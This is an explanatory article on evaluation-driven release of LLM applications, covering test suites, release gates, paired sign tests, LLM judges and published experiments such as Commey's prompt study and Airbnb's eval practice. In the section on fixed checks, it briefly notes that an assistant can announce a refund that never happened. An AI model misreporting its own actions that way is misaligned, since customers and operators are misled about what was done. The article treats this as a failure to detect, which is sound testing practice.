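# Evaluation-driven release of AI systems: baselines, candidate comparison and decision records

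## What evaluation-driven release means

Evaluation-driven release is a way of deciding when to change an AI system that people already use. The team running the system keeps a set of test cases. Before releasing a change, the team runs the current and changed versions on those cases, compares the scores against criteria it set beforehand, and records what it decided and why. If the changed version does worse, the team doesn't release it until someone fixes the loss or knowingly accepts it.

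The systems covered here are mostly applications built on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on a large amount of text and responds to text with text. One example is an assistant that answers a shop's customers. The company behind the application usually rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, adds its own instructions (the *prompt*), documents and software, and keeps adjusting all three. An *evaluation*, or *eval*, is a repeatable test that runs such a system on chosen inputs and scores the outputs.

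### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Why does AI need its own release practice, when software teams were testing changes before release long before language models existed? An ordinary test supplies an input and checks the output against a known right answer. For example, a function that adds 8 percent tax to a $100 price should return $108, and it will keep returning $108 until someone changes the code.

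A language model offers no such guarantee. The same question asked twice can produce different wording, and sometimes a different answer, so a single pass is weak evidence of reliability. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Evaluation best practices*, gives this variability as the reason traditional testing methods are insufficient. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates the effect for an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools over several steps. If the agent succeeds at a task 75 percent of the time, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. For an assistant that deals with the public, the 42 percent figure matters more, since every customer expects the right answer.

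Good answers also come in many forms. "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" and "It should be with you by Tuesday" are both fine, but a test that accepts only one exact sentence would fail the other. A looser test that checks only for the word "Tuesday" would also pass "I can't promise Tuesday".

In ordinary code, a programmer can often trace which functions a change affects. This is harder with a prompt because the model processes all of it for every request, so a sentence added to fix one kind of answer can alter others. Deleting a sentence is just as risky. A guide to continuous evals by Anthropic gives the example of an insurer that uses an AI coding agent. A developer shortens the agent's standing instructions and cuts a line against logging the full responses of the claims service. The line looks redundant because other safeguards already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs.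 But when the agent next adds debug logging, it logs whole responses, including an untagged free-text field that holds a customer's name and phone number. The insurer's own policy script passes the result, and only an eval written from an earlier logging task catches the problem.

### What can change in a running system

Prompts are only one of the things a team can alter. A change to any of the following can cause a *regression*, the loss of something the system did well before:

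- The prompt, as at the insurer.
- The model. The team may swap in a newer or cheaper one, or the provider may update the model behind the same name.
- The settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words or how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Turning the reasoning down saves money and may cost accuracy.
- Retrieval, the search step that fetches documents for the model to work from. This can change without any engineer's involvement: someone in another department rewrites the returns policy, and the assistant starts drawing on new text.
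- The tools the model can call, such as an order lookup. OpenAI warns of tools that return ambiguous labels, for instance an order number under the bare name "on".
- The *router*, the component that sends each request to a particular model or server. A new rule there can send hard questions to a weak model while every model stays exactly as it was.

When one of these changes goes wrong, the system doesn't crash and still produces fluent answers, but some of them are worse. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) describes systems that "silently regress". *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes freezing a compact set of high-value cases and rerunning it automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the documents changes. Research covers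 some of these changes better than others. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which groups of cases to rerun first when the testing budget is limited, leaves changes to retrieval, tools and settings to future work.

### The loop, once around

Suppose an online retailer runs an assistant that answers questions about orders, handles returns and issues refunds of up to $100. Customers complain that it rambles, so an engineer has written a shorter prompt. The version with the shorter prompt is the *candidate*, and it must match or beat the scores of the *baseline*, the version now in use.

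The team starts by stating its objective, which is to make answers shorter without losing accuracy on orders, returns or refunds. Even an objective that seems this obvious is worth writing down because, as Anthropic observes, two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the assistant should treat an odd case. Writing evals forces them to settle it. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends that engineers share ownership of what counts as a good answer with people who know the work, here the customer-service staff.

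The *test suite* is the maintained, versioned collection of cases. It needn't be large at first. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to a system have big effects, which a few cases are enough to reveal. A mature system needs more. The retailer takes its cases from complaints and chat logs, and adds some that are rare or hostile, such as a customer who tries to talk the assistant into a refund on someone else's order. It also needs cases where the assistant should refuse, because an assistant that refunds everybody would get full marks on a suite made up only of deserved refunds. Anthropic considers a case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it.

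The team then chooses how to score the answers, and it has three methods to choose from.

*Fixed checks* are ordinary code. They can test whether the assistant verified the customer's identity, whether the refund was $100 or less, and whether the refund exists in the payments database. The last check matters because an assistant can announce a refund that never happened. Fixed checks are fast, use little compute, and give the same result every time, but they can't assess tone, and they fail good answers that take an unexpected form.

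An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria, such as whether the assistant explained the resolution clearly. It can score open-ended answers at a fraction of the cost of human reviewers. OpenAI reports that strong judges agree with human raters over 80 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agree with one another. Judges also have known biases, including a preference for longer responses. A judge with that bias would give this retailer's candidate lower scores for the brevity the team wanted. Scores can also vary from run to run, so a team has to reduce that variation before using them to decide on a release.

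*Human review* gives the best judgments, but it is slow and expensive, and experts disagree with each other. Teams commonly use it for samples and hard cases, and to check that the LLM judge's judgments match those of people.

Before running anything, the team sets its *thresholds*, the scores or changes in score at which the decision changes. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist from Google, recommends using both absolute and relative thresholds for each important *slice*, a subset of cases that the team scores separately. An absolute threshold might require an error rate below 5 percent, and a relative one might allow the error rate to rise by less than 1 percent compared with the last released version. Our retailer requires an overall pass rate at least equal to the baseline's, allows no slice to fall by more than five percentage points, and blocks any candidate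 that pays out more than $100. These rules make up its *release gate*, which can let the candidate ship, hold it for review or reject it. Gates differ considerably in how they combine several scores into one decision.

Baseline and candidate now run on the same cases, so that a difference in scores can't come from one of them having had easier questions. Imagine these results:

| Slice | Cases | Baseline passes | Candidate passes |
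|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 120 | 108 (90%) | 116 (97%) |
| Returns | 50 | 45 (90%) | 46 (92%) |
| Refunds | 30 | 27 (90%) | 21 (70%) |
| All | 200 | 180 (90%) | 183 (91.5%) |

The shorter prompt has the better total score, but its score on the refund slice has dropped by twenty points, so the gate holds the candidate. Thirty cases is a small sample and some of the gap may be chance, so an engineer reruns them and reads the failed conversations. The shorter prompt omits the instruction to verify identity before paying. The engineer restores it, the new candidate passes, and the team approves it.

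The approval goes into a *decision record*, a dated document stating what the team compared, what it found, what it decided, who decided and why. Liang also wants it to include known blind spots, any waivers and a justification for any threshold change. That seems right, because a team under pressure to ship can pass a failing candidate by improving it or by lowering the threshold, and only a record shows later which it did.

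Everything so far is *offline evaluation*, which means testing on stored cases before users see the change. It is quick and exposes no customer to a bad answer, but it covers only the situations that someone put in the suite. So the team ships by *gradual rollout*, releasing the candidate to a small share of traffic and widening that share only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, the team returns to the previous version, which is called a *rollback*.

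An *A/B test* also begins with a share of the traffic, but its purpose is to compare outcomes for users. The team gives the candidate to a random share of users and compares them with everyone else on measures such as how many contact a human agent afterwards or come back with the same problem. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is due to the change. Offline scores are stand-ins for such outcomes and can be poor ones. Breck and colleagues suggest testing this by giving some users a deliberately worse model and checking whether the outcomes that matter fall along with the offline scores. For public-facing products, OpenAI describes evals as complements to A/B tests, not replacements.

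The last step leads back to the first, because when the assistant fails a real customer in a new way, the team turns that conversation into a case. At Anthropic, the team responsible for an incident is advised to write the eval for it, which then stays in the suite permanently. Once every plausible candidate passes a case, it no longer separates good candidates from bad ones, and the team has to find harder cases.

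### Where the practice comes from

Writing the test first comes from test-driven development, one of a family of programming methods that took shape around 1999. The programmer writes a test that fails, writes just enough code to make it pass, tidies up and starts again. Behaviour-driven development extended this by phrasing tests as scenarios that customers and managers could read, and OpenAI compares writing evals to it. Both methods assume that a finished program passes all its tests, so they offer little guidance on a program that passes 90 percent of them one day and 91.5 percent the next.

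Machine-learning teams had to deal with this because nobody expects a model that predicts ad clicks to be right every time. *The ML Test Score* sets out 28 tests and monitoring practices drawn from Google's production systems, and they cover much of the loop above. An automated check must approve or veto each newly trained model before it serves users. The list also includes small-scale releases and rollback. To show why slices matter, Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose global accuracy rises by 1 percent while its accuracy for one country drops by 50 percent. Even at Google, none of the tests was used by more than 80 percent of the several dozen teams surveyed.

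For LLM agents the fullest statement comes from Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. They reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools, frameworks and platforms, and found that 125 of the academic sources evaluated agents only before deployment. Just 39 of the 134 reported using the results to improve the design, against 22 of the 27 industry sources. (The main search dates from June 2024, so the proportions may have moved.) Their answer is a process model with four steps:

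1. Write an evaluation plan from users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's design, ranking scenarios by how much harm a failure would do.
2. Develop test cases from public benchmarks, domain documents, experts and synthetic data. For a tax assistant, tax professionals might supply disputes over home-office deductions, and an LLM might generate rare situations such as a merger.
3. Evaluate offline and then online, which here means monitoring real use, and look at intermediate steps such as plans and tool calls as well as final answers. Ambiguous or high-risk results go to a person.
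4. Analyse the results and improve the system, then update the cases and the written argument that the system is safe.

In this model, evaluation governs the agent for as long as the agent runs, including at release. However, Xia and colleagues also want agents to adjust themselves while running, by switching tools or updating their memory in response to feedback, and these adjustments reach users without passing any gate. They concede that too many such changes could destabilise the system. A team that wants to compare every change with a baseline first would have to restrict these adjustments, or at least count them as changes.

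The developers' current advice is close to the academic model but simpler. OpenAI lists five steps: define the objective, collect a dataset, define metrics, run and compare evals, and evaluate continuously, with evals running on every change. It warns against "vibe-based evals", where a team ships because the system seems to be working. The list has no separate step for making or recording the decision. Anthropic's guide to continuous evals does include a gate, which stops a change to an agent's instructions from merging when evals fail. The tools are less settled than the advice. OpenAI has scheduled its hosted Evals platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, and since June OpenAI's *Evals*, a collection of worked recipes, has included instructions for moving to another tool, Promptfoo. That is a good reason for teams to keep cases and thresholds in files they control.

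The practice has no settled name. Xia and colleagues use the term "evaluation-driven development", as does an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, whose writers add that the idea is not new to people who build machine-learning products. OpenAI shortens it to "eval-driven development". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses "evaluation-driven iteration" for a cycle of defining requirements, testing, diagnosing failures and fixing them, while Liang prefers "acceptance test-driven". Most of these names cover the whole process of building an application. Evaluation-driven release is the part of that process in which test results can stop a change from reaching users.

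It is harder to establish how much evaluation-driven release helps than how to do it. Liang sketches a controlled study but leaves it for future work. Teams with the same application, budget and time would either write their tests first, adjust prompts by eye, or build first and run a benchmark afterwards. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that "definitive processes have yet to emerge" for evals tailored to a particular business. Much of the published advice rests on what its writers have seen work in their own teams and with their customers.

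## Testing a prompt change against a baseline: a 2026 experiment

The retailer's numbers were invented, but real prompt changes can also raise the overall score while lowering the score on one slice. Commey (2026) produced this pattern on a desktop computer in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (which has also appeared as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*), with test cases and code that anyone can rerun. The paper tests a change that many developers make without much thought, which is adding general good advice to a prompt written for one task.

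### Two models, three suites, five prompts

Commey used two small open models, Llama 3 8B from Meta and Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba. Both ran in quantized form, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely, on a Mac mini with 16 gigabytes of memory. The temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the choice of words, was zero. Each model faced three suites of 30 cases:

- *Extraction.* The model reads something like an invoice, a support ticket or meeting notes and returns the facts as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The reply must be JSON and nothing else.
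- *Document answers.* The model answers a question from supplied sources, cites them with bracketed numbers, and says it doesn't know when the answer isn't there.
- *Instruction following.* The model has to obey a constraint, such as an exact number of bullet points or a word limit, or refuse a request it shouldn't fulfil.

The experiment ran every case under five prompts. Condition A, the baseline, combines the task's own prompt with a minimal system prompt (the standing instructions given before the user's message). B adds a short wrapper telling the model to follow instructions. C appends generic rules to the user's message. D adds a full "improved" system prompt. In the paper's first version, from January 2026, D's rules included returning JSON without code-block markers, citing sources in brackets and leaving out any preamble. E also adds general guidance but explicitly preserves each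 task's requirements, such as returning only JSON or using only the supplied sources, to test whether extra advice does harm even when it contradicts nothing.

Fixed checks tested whether the whole reply parsed as JSON, whether the required fields and citation markers were present, whether an expected term appeared in the answer, and whether the counts were right. The main score was the *all-pass rate*, the share of cases in which every check succeeded. This measure is strict because a correct answer without its citation marker fails just like a wrong one.

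These are the cases passed, with totals added:

| Model and suite | A: baseline | B: wrapper | C: generic rules | D: full improved | E: non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| **Qwen 2.5, total of 90** | **50** | **48** | **48** | **65** | **69** |
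| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| **Llama 3, total of 90** | **39** | **39** | **44** | **68** | **69** |

### What the total hides

Adding generic rules raised Qwen 2.5's extraction score from 4 to 22 and lowered its document-answer score from 26 to 9, while its total moved only from 50 to 48. Someone watching only the total would miss a large gain in one product and a large loss in another. The wrapper also scored 48, though it barely changed anything. The two candidates therefore have the same total but differ by 18 cases on extraction and 15 on document answers.

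The full improved prompt is more dangerous because a release gate that checks only the average would approve it. Qwen 2.5's total rises from 50 to 65, even though its result for document answers falls from 26 to 16.

The total also depends on how many cases each suite contains. Here every suite counts equally, and the full improved prompt raises Qwen's pass rate from 56 to 72 percent. If the suites were weighted for an application where 80 percent of requests are document questions and the other two tasks make up 10 percent each, the pass rate for the same replies would fall from 77 to 59 percent. Matching the weights to real traffic is worthwhile, but a large gain on a common task can still offset a collapse on a rare one.

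The retailer's gate, which limits losses in any slice to five points, would hold back D and E on both models because of their losses on the document suite, even though they have the best totals in the table. Generic rules would fail the gate on Qwen 2.5 but pass it on Llama 3, where the total rises by five and no suite's score falls. Approval of a prompt on one model is therefore weak evidence that it would pass on another.

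*CASPER* takes up an argument by Ma and colleagues that single cases are too fine a unit for tracking regressions and overall averages are too coarse. A useful slice groups related cases on which the system does uniformly well or uniformly badly. Commey's document suite doesn't quite meet that standard, since it mixes questions the sources answer with questions they don't. A prompt that made the model answer more often could improve results on the first group but worsen them on the second. However, splitting 30 cases further would leave very few in each slice.

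### Counting lost and gained cases

A slice's total can also hide changes. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes an extreme example from Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Exactly one of the two models was right on each of 241 questions, yet their totals differed by only one question.

The remedy is to compare the two versions case by case. A case is *lost* if the baseline passes it and the candidate fails it, and *gained* if the reverse happens. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls lost cases "negative flips". The change in the total number of passes is the number of gained cases minus the number of lost cases.

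These two counts are all that the *exact sign test* needs, which in this setting is the same as the exact McNemar test. Cases that both versions pass, or both fail, drop out because they favour neither version. If the change made no real difference, each remaining case would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. With *n* such cases, of which *k* fall on the smaller side, the two-sided p-value is

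p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *n*, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided if only chance were at work. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses an example with 20 cases, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. Nine cases changed, so p = 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or about 0.04.

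Pairing matters because cases differ in difficulty, and comparing two separate pass rates treats those differences as noise. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses a paired test to compare language models for Yiddish, gives this as the reason the test is more powerful than unpaired ones. If a candidate's score on 30 cases falls from 20 to 14 because it loses six cases and gains none, the sign test gives p = 0.03, whereas a standard test for two independent samples gives about 0.12.

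Commey reports totals with a confidence interval for each and doesn't publish the paired counts. The totals still limit what those counts can be. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 means that losses exceed gains by 17. The baseline failed only four document cases, so the candidate can have gained four at most. That leaves five possibilities:

| Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.00008 |
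| 19 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.0005 |
| 21 | 4 | 0.0009 |

In either case, p is below 0.001. The results table has 24 comparisons with a baseline (two models, three suites, four candidates), so about one could fall below 0.05 by chance. Multiplying the worst p-value by 24, a standard and conservative correction, gives 0.02, so this regression is still significant at the 0.05 level.

Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16 under the full improved prompt could not be statistically significant, whichever of the 30 cases changed. The p-value is lowest if three cases were lost and none gained, which gives p = 2/8 = 0.25. Every other pairing includes some gains and has a higher p-value, up to 0.69. The suite is therefore too small to show whether the prompt does harm. Commey's rough guide is 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference.

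The same arithmetic applies to the candidates with the best totals. Qwen's fall from 26 to 16 on documents under the full improved prompt has a p-value between 0.002 and 0.03, which is significant on its own but doubtful after the correction for 24 comparisons. Its fall from 26 to 21 under the non-conflicting prompt has a p-value of at least 0.06. This weakens the paper's suggestion that advice can hurt even when it contradicts nothing in the task. The suggestion may be true, but a loss of five cases on one model and three on the other is little evidence for it.

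Running the test on all 90 cases at once would be a mistake, because gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. For Qwen 2.5 under generic rules, the pooled test shows no significant change (p is at least 0.87), but the gain on extraction and the loss on documents are each significant (p below 0.001).

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The sign test assumes that the cases are independent, but some of these are not. Commey wrote 15 of the 30 document cases by hand and generated the rest from templates. If a prompt breaks one template, every case made from it may fail, and the test then counts one failure several times. If the 17 lost cases came from only six separate failures, p would be about 0.03 instead of 0.00002. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, had the same problem when testing whether rewriting long prompts helps models obey them.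 For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary test suggested that rewriting did slight harm, with p = 0.03. After they accounted for many test items sharing the same prompt, p rose to 0.49.

Randomness in the replies is less of a worry. The main experiment ran each case once, but for the first version of the paper Commey repeated every case five times, 1,000 calls in all, and got identical results each time. Those calls went to one local installation at temperature zero, so a team using a hosted model can't count on the same consistency.

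The extraction gains deserve more suspicion than the document losses. A baseline that passes 0 of 30 cases is unlikely to be in use anywhere, and Commey concedes that a better hand-tuned baseline might shrink or reverse some of the differences. Llama 3's extraction result did reverse between the paper's two versions. In the first, the baseline passed all 20 cases and the full improved prompt lowered the score to 90 percent. In the current version, the baseline scores 0 and the improved prompt scores 93 percent. The suite has grown by ten cases, but the more likely cause is a change in the check, which could once pick JSON out of surrounding text and now fails any reply that has something around the JSON. Whether the new prompt helped or hurt extraction therefore depended on what the team's software would accept, which a team needs to decide before it compares prompts.

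The document checks have a similar weakness. They look for citation markers and expected terms, but don't test whether a cited passage supports the claim. Under generic rules, Qwen 2.5 passed 51 percent of the individual document checks but only 30 percent of the cases, so some of the failed replies met part of the requirements. Some may have been good answers that lacked only a bracketed number. Omitting citations is still a regression for a product that promises them, though a less serious one than giving false answers.

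Commey also designed the tasks, prompts and checks alone, which leaves room for unintended bias. The cases were made to show a trade-off, so they can't be used to estimate how common trade-offs are in real traffic. The experiment does show that a plausible improvement can do serious damage in one slice while barely changing the total.

### Do stronger models make the same trade-offs?

Both of Commey's models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a desktop computer. A better model could reasonably be expected to cope with some clumsy advice in its prompt.

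Lai and Huang (2026) provide the best evidence against that in *FutureBench*. They asked models about news events and gave them a passage containing either the correct answer or a planted false one. The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give the answer it believed. The candidate prompt, Verify, sounds safer. It told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline.

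On 1,827 questions about events that the models could have learned about in training, Verify made all five tested models accept the false answer more often. The rate rose from 43 to 75 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 34 to 87 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. Verify also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with honest passages from 92 to 63 percent, mostly because the model declined to answer. In the paired counts that Lai and Huang publish, o4-mini switched to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on six.

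The effect also depended on how recent the events were. On 1,802 questions about events after the models' training data ended, Verify reduced Llama 4 Maverick's acceptance of false answers by 12 points, but raised it by 6 points on older events. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested only on the newer events, accepted false answers less often by 11 points, almost entirely because it declined to answer, and its accuracy with true passages dropped from 72 to 56 percent.

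To find the cause, Lai and Huang separated Verify's two parts on 902 of the newer questions. Telling a model to give the passage priority, with no mention of checking, raised acceptance of false answers in all five models that received the full set of prompts. Switching from that prompt to Verify lowered acceptance, by a lot in Llama 4 Maverick and hardly at all in o4-mini. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, recovered 611 of the 707 correct answers that o4-mini had lost on the older events.

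One limitation of these results is that an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, both wrote the passages and judged the replies, with no human review. Another is that Lai and Huang count some replies as failures for following the prompt, since Verify tells the model to answer from the passage. Answering from the passage is correct in Commey's document suite, where the sources are supposed to be the only authority. The loss of accuracy on true passages is a regression under either standard.

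Anand and Chattaraj offer a partial explanation for why added rules do harm. They put between one and 20 simple instructions in a prompt and used code to check whether the model followed each one. With one instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all complied about 96 percent of the time. With 20, compliance fell to 60, 20 and 43 percent respectively. Some combinations are impossible; "output JSON", for example, is incompatible with nine of the other instructions. But about 12 percent of the possible pairs also failed more often than the instructions' separate success rates predicted. Having a model reorganise the instructions recovered 11 points for GPT-5-mini and nothing measurable for Sonnet, so a repair that works on one model may not work on another. Random combinations of instructions are messier than most real prompts, so the percentages shouldn't be read as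 estimates for a typical product.

The prompt also affects how often changing models causes regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another.

For newer models, the evidence is mostly advice from their developers, and it favours shorter prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise and make answers mechanical. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends reconsidering which instructions and guardrails are still necessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the system prompt in its coding agent,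 Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Stronger models may well need less advice, but a team still has to find out which lines it can delete, because a wrong guess can do harm, as the insurer's missing line about logging showed.

### From a failure mode to evidence

Running the right cases is only half of what a release decision needs. Someone who wasn't there should be able to see why the team chose them and whether the scores mean what the team thinks. Commey's proposal for this is the *Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite*, a list of the least that a team should keep. It has a core tier for every application and further tiers for systems that answer from documents and for agents:

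| Tier | Typical failure modes | What the team keeps | Evidence that the test works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Format drift, prompt regressions, unsafe refusals, gaps in coverage | Test cases, prompt and model versions, automated checks, a sample scored by people | Confidence intervals on pass rates; human audit of the metrics |
| Documents | Missed documents, unsupported claims, wrong or missing citations | Correct source for each question, search logs, citation checks, unanswerable questions | Search accuracy; audit of whether citations support the claims |
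| Agents | Misused tools, unsafe actions, poor recovery from errors | Task traces, tool logs, sandbox outputs, approval records | Success rate per tool; review of traces; replay of failures in a sandbox |

The table reads from left to right as a chain. A team starts with a requirement for the system, such as answering only from company documents. It then names a way the system could violate that requirement, such as making an unsupported claim. Next, it keeps the cases and checks that would expose the failure, including questions the documents can't answer. Finally, it collects evidence that the checks catch the failure, here by having people compare a sample of citations with the claims they should support. Commey argues that a test missing one of these links can still help with debugging but is hard to audit or compare across versions.

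The last link, the audit, is the easiest to skip. Commey's own document suite has the cases, the versions and the automated checks, but no audit of whether the citations support the claims, so its results don't distinguish a missing bracket from a false answer. The core tier could also require each case's result under both versions, as well as confidence intervals on pass rates. Saving these results takes almost no extra work, and a reviewer could then count the lost and gained cases instead of working out bounds for them.

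## Building tests and steadying the scores at Airbnb

Commey invented the tasks and so already knew which failures the tests should catch. A company with a live product has to discover how its system fails, and it then needs scores steady enough to show whether a change has helped. Airbnb published two accounts of this work in 2026. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, describes how Airbnb's teams build tests for features such as review highlights and AI customer support. *From weeks to a day*, by Saberidokht, describes what the company did about scores that moved when nothing had improved.

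### Reading before testing

Girme and colleagues' one rule for teams that don't know where to start is to look at the data. A team builds a prototype and runs about 100 inputs through it, inventing them if necessary. People then read every output. They also read the *traces*, the records of intermediate steps such as searches and tool calls, because an assistant can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. The team writes tests only after sorting the mistakes into groups.

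The worked example is a simplified and fictionalised version of a real project, an assistant that answers questions about a travel platform's support policies. Among 100 answers, the team finds 15 with policy details that appear in none of the source documents, 8 that are correct but too long, 5 refusals of valid questions and 3 with broken JSON. Ordinary code can catch the broken JSON, but catching the invented policies requires an LLM judge that compares each answer with the documents. That judge is the check most worth building, because invented policies are both the most common failure and the one most likely to mislead a customer.

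A team that began with a general helpfulness score could easily miss them, because an invented refund policy may sound helpful. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Hamel Husain, who advises companies on AI products, describes teams celebrating a higher "helpfulness score" that was unrelated to their users' problems.

Reading 100 outputs can also miss rare failures. It has a 5 percent chance of missing a failure that affects 3 percent of requests, and a 37 percent chance of missing one that affects 1 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). So the reading has to continue after release. In the worked example, the team then tests 5,000 cases and runs its checks every day on 5 percent of live traffic, with personal details removed. People review the flagged outputs, and the team adds tests for new kinds of failure.

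Girme and colleagues advise keeping three to five well-calibrated judges instead of 20 or 30 noisy ones. If each judge had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about an unchanged system, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72 percent with 25 independent judges and 19 percent with four. Engineers who see a false alarm at most releases will soon stop investigating alarms.

Each judge should cover one quality, use a different model from the one that wrote the output, and have a few scored examples in its prompt. For instance, a readability judge gives an explanation of a rental listing 1 if it reads cleanly and 0 if it has any fault on a fixed list. "The listing mentions a pool!" gets 0 because "listing" is internal vocabulary and the sentence ends in an exclamation mark. People would disagree about a vaguer question, such as whether the text is up to standard, and a model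 would answer it no better.

### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate a judge, the team asks a subject expert to label 50 to 100 examples, including bad ones. It runs the judge on the same examples, reads the disagreements, revises the judge's instructions and repeats this until percent agreement reaches the high 80s or 90s. If experts disagree with one another, Girme and colleagues tell the team to stop and resolve those disagreements first.

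In the worked example, a product manager labels 60 answers, and the judge that checks whether answers are faithful to the documents agrees with 78 percent of the labels, or about 47. The disagreements show that the judge has been marking accurate paraphrases as unfaithful. A clearer rubric with more examples raises agreement to 88 percent, or about 53. That is encouraging, but with only 60 labels, the 95 percent confidence interval for the new rate runs from about 78 to 94 percent. The team also measured the improvement on the same examples it had used to improve the judge, so it would be safer to keep some labelled answers aside for a final check.

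A judge can also agree with people on most answers without detecting any errors. Since 15 of the prototype's 100 answers contained invented policies, a judge that passed everything would have judged 85 of them correctly. The team therefore needs to count two kinds of error separately. A *false pass* is an output that the judge passes and a person would fail, and it can let a regression through. A *false failure* is a good output that the judge fails, and it can hold back a good candidate.

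Airbnb's example doesn't separate the two, but both can be calculated from rates reported in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). The study tested EvalGen, a tool that drafts checks, as code or LLM judges, and keeps those that best match a person's grades. In the medical task, a model extracted facts such as symptoms from 84 transcripts of doctor–patient calls without revealing personal information. In the product task, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output by hand. The researchers also ran SPADE, an older tool that chooses its criteria without human input.

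| Task and tool | Agreement with people | False passes | False failures | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 71% | 18 of 27 bad outputs | about 6 of 57 good outputs | 0.26 |
| Product, EvalGen | 67% | 13 of 49 | 20 of 51 | 0.34 |
| Product, SPADE | 55% | 25 of 49 | 20 of 51 | 0.10 |

The medical checks have the highest agreement in the table, yet they pass two-thirds of the bad outputs. Passing everything would have produced 68 percent agreement on that task, only three points less. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

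κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person assigned passes and failures independently, each at their usual rate. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The product checks from EvalGen have a higher kappa than the medical ones. Girme and colleagues suggest kappa as an option, but a release gate also needs separate limits on false passes and false failures, because the two errors do different amounts of harm. For the retailer's refund cases, a false pass could mean paying the wrong person.

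The results in the two product rows also support keeping few judges. EvalGen's four checks caught 36 bad outputs, compared with 24 for SPADE's nine, and both sets produced the same number of false failures. One of SPADE's checks was a function that searched for phrases such as "never order".

Narrow questions also help steady the scores. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, had two Claude models judge the outcomes of conversations with SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates. The kappa between the models was 0.63 when they labelled the outcomes directly, and 0.81 when they answered small factual questions and fixed rules worked out the outcome. Kappa measures only agreement, though, and two related models could share the same mistakes.

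### Whether to write the tests first

Airbnb calls its method eval-driven development and compares it to test-driven development. Anthropic recommends a practice of the same name. In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no", referring to the literal version, where a team writes evaluators before it builds the feature.

The best argument for writing tests first comes from products that don't work yet. Anthropic builds some features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months, so tests for them mostly fail at first. When a new model arrives, a team can rerun the tests and learn within hours or days which features now work, while a team without tests may spend weeks finding out. Starting early also lets a team turn product requirements directly into test cases. Later, it may have to reconstruct those requirements from the behaviour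 of a live system, which is dangerous in a release process because whatever the baseline happens to do can become the definition of correct.

Husain and Shankar reply that a language model can fail in too many ways to predict, and that some of the failures people write tests for in advance never happen. They prefer to start with *error analysis*, which means reading outputs and sorting the errors, and to write evaluators only for errors they have found and that are worth the effort of testing.

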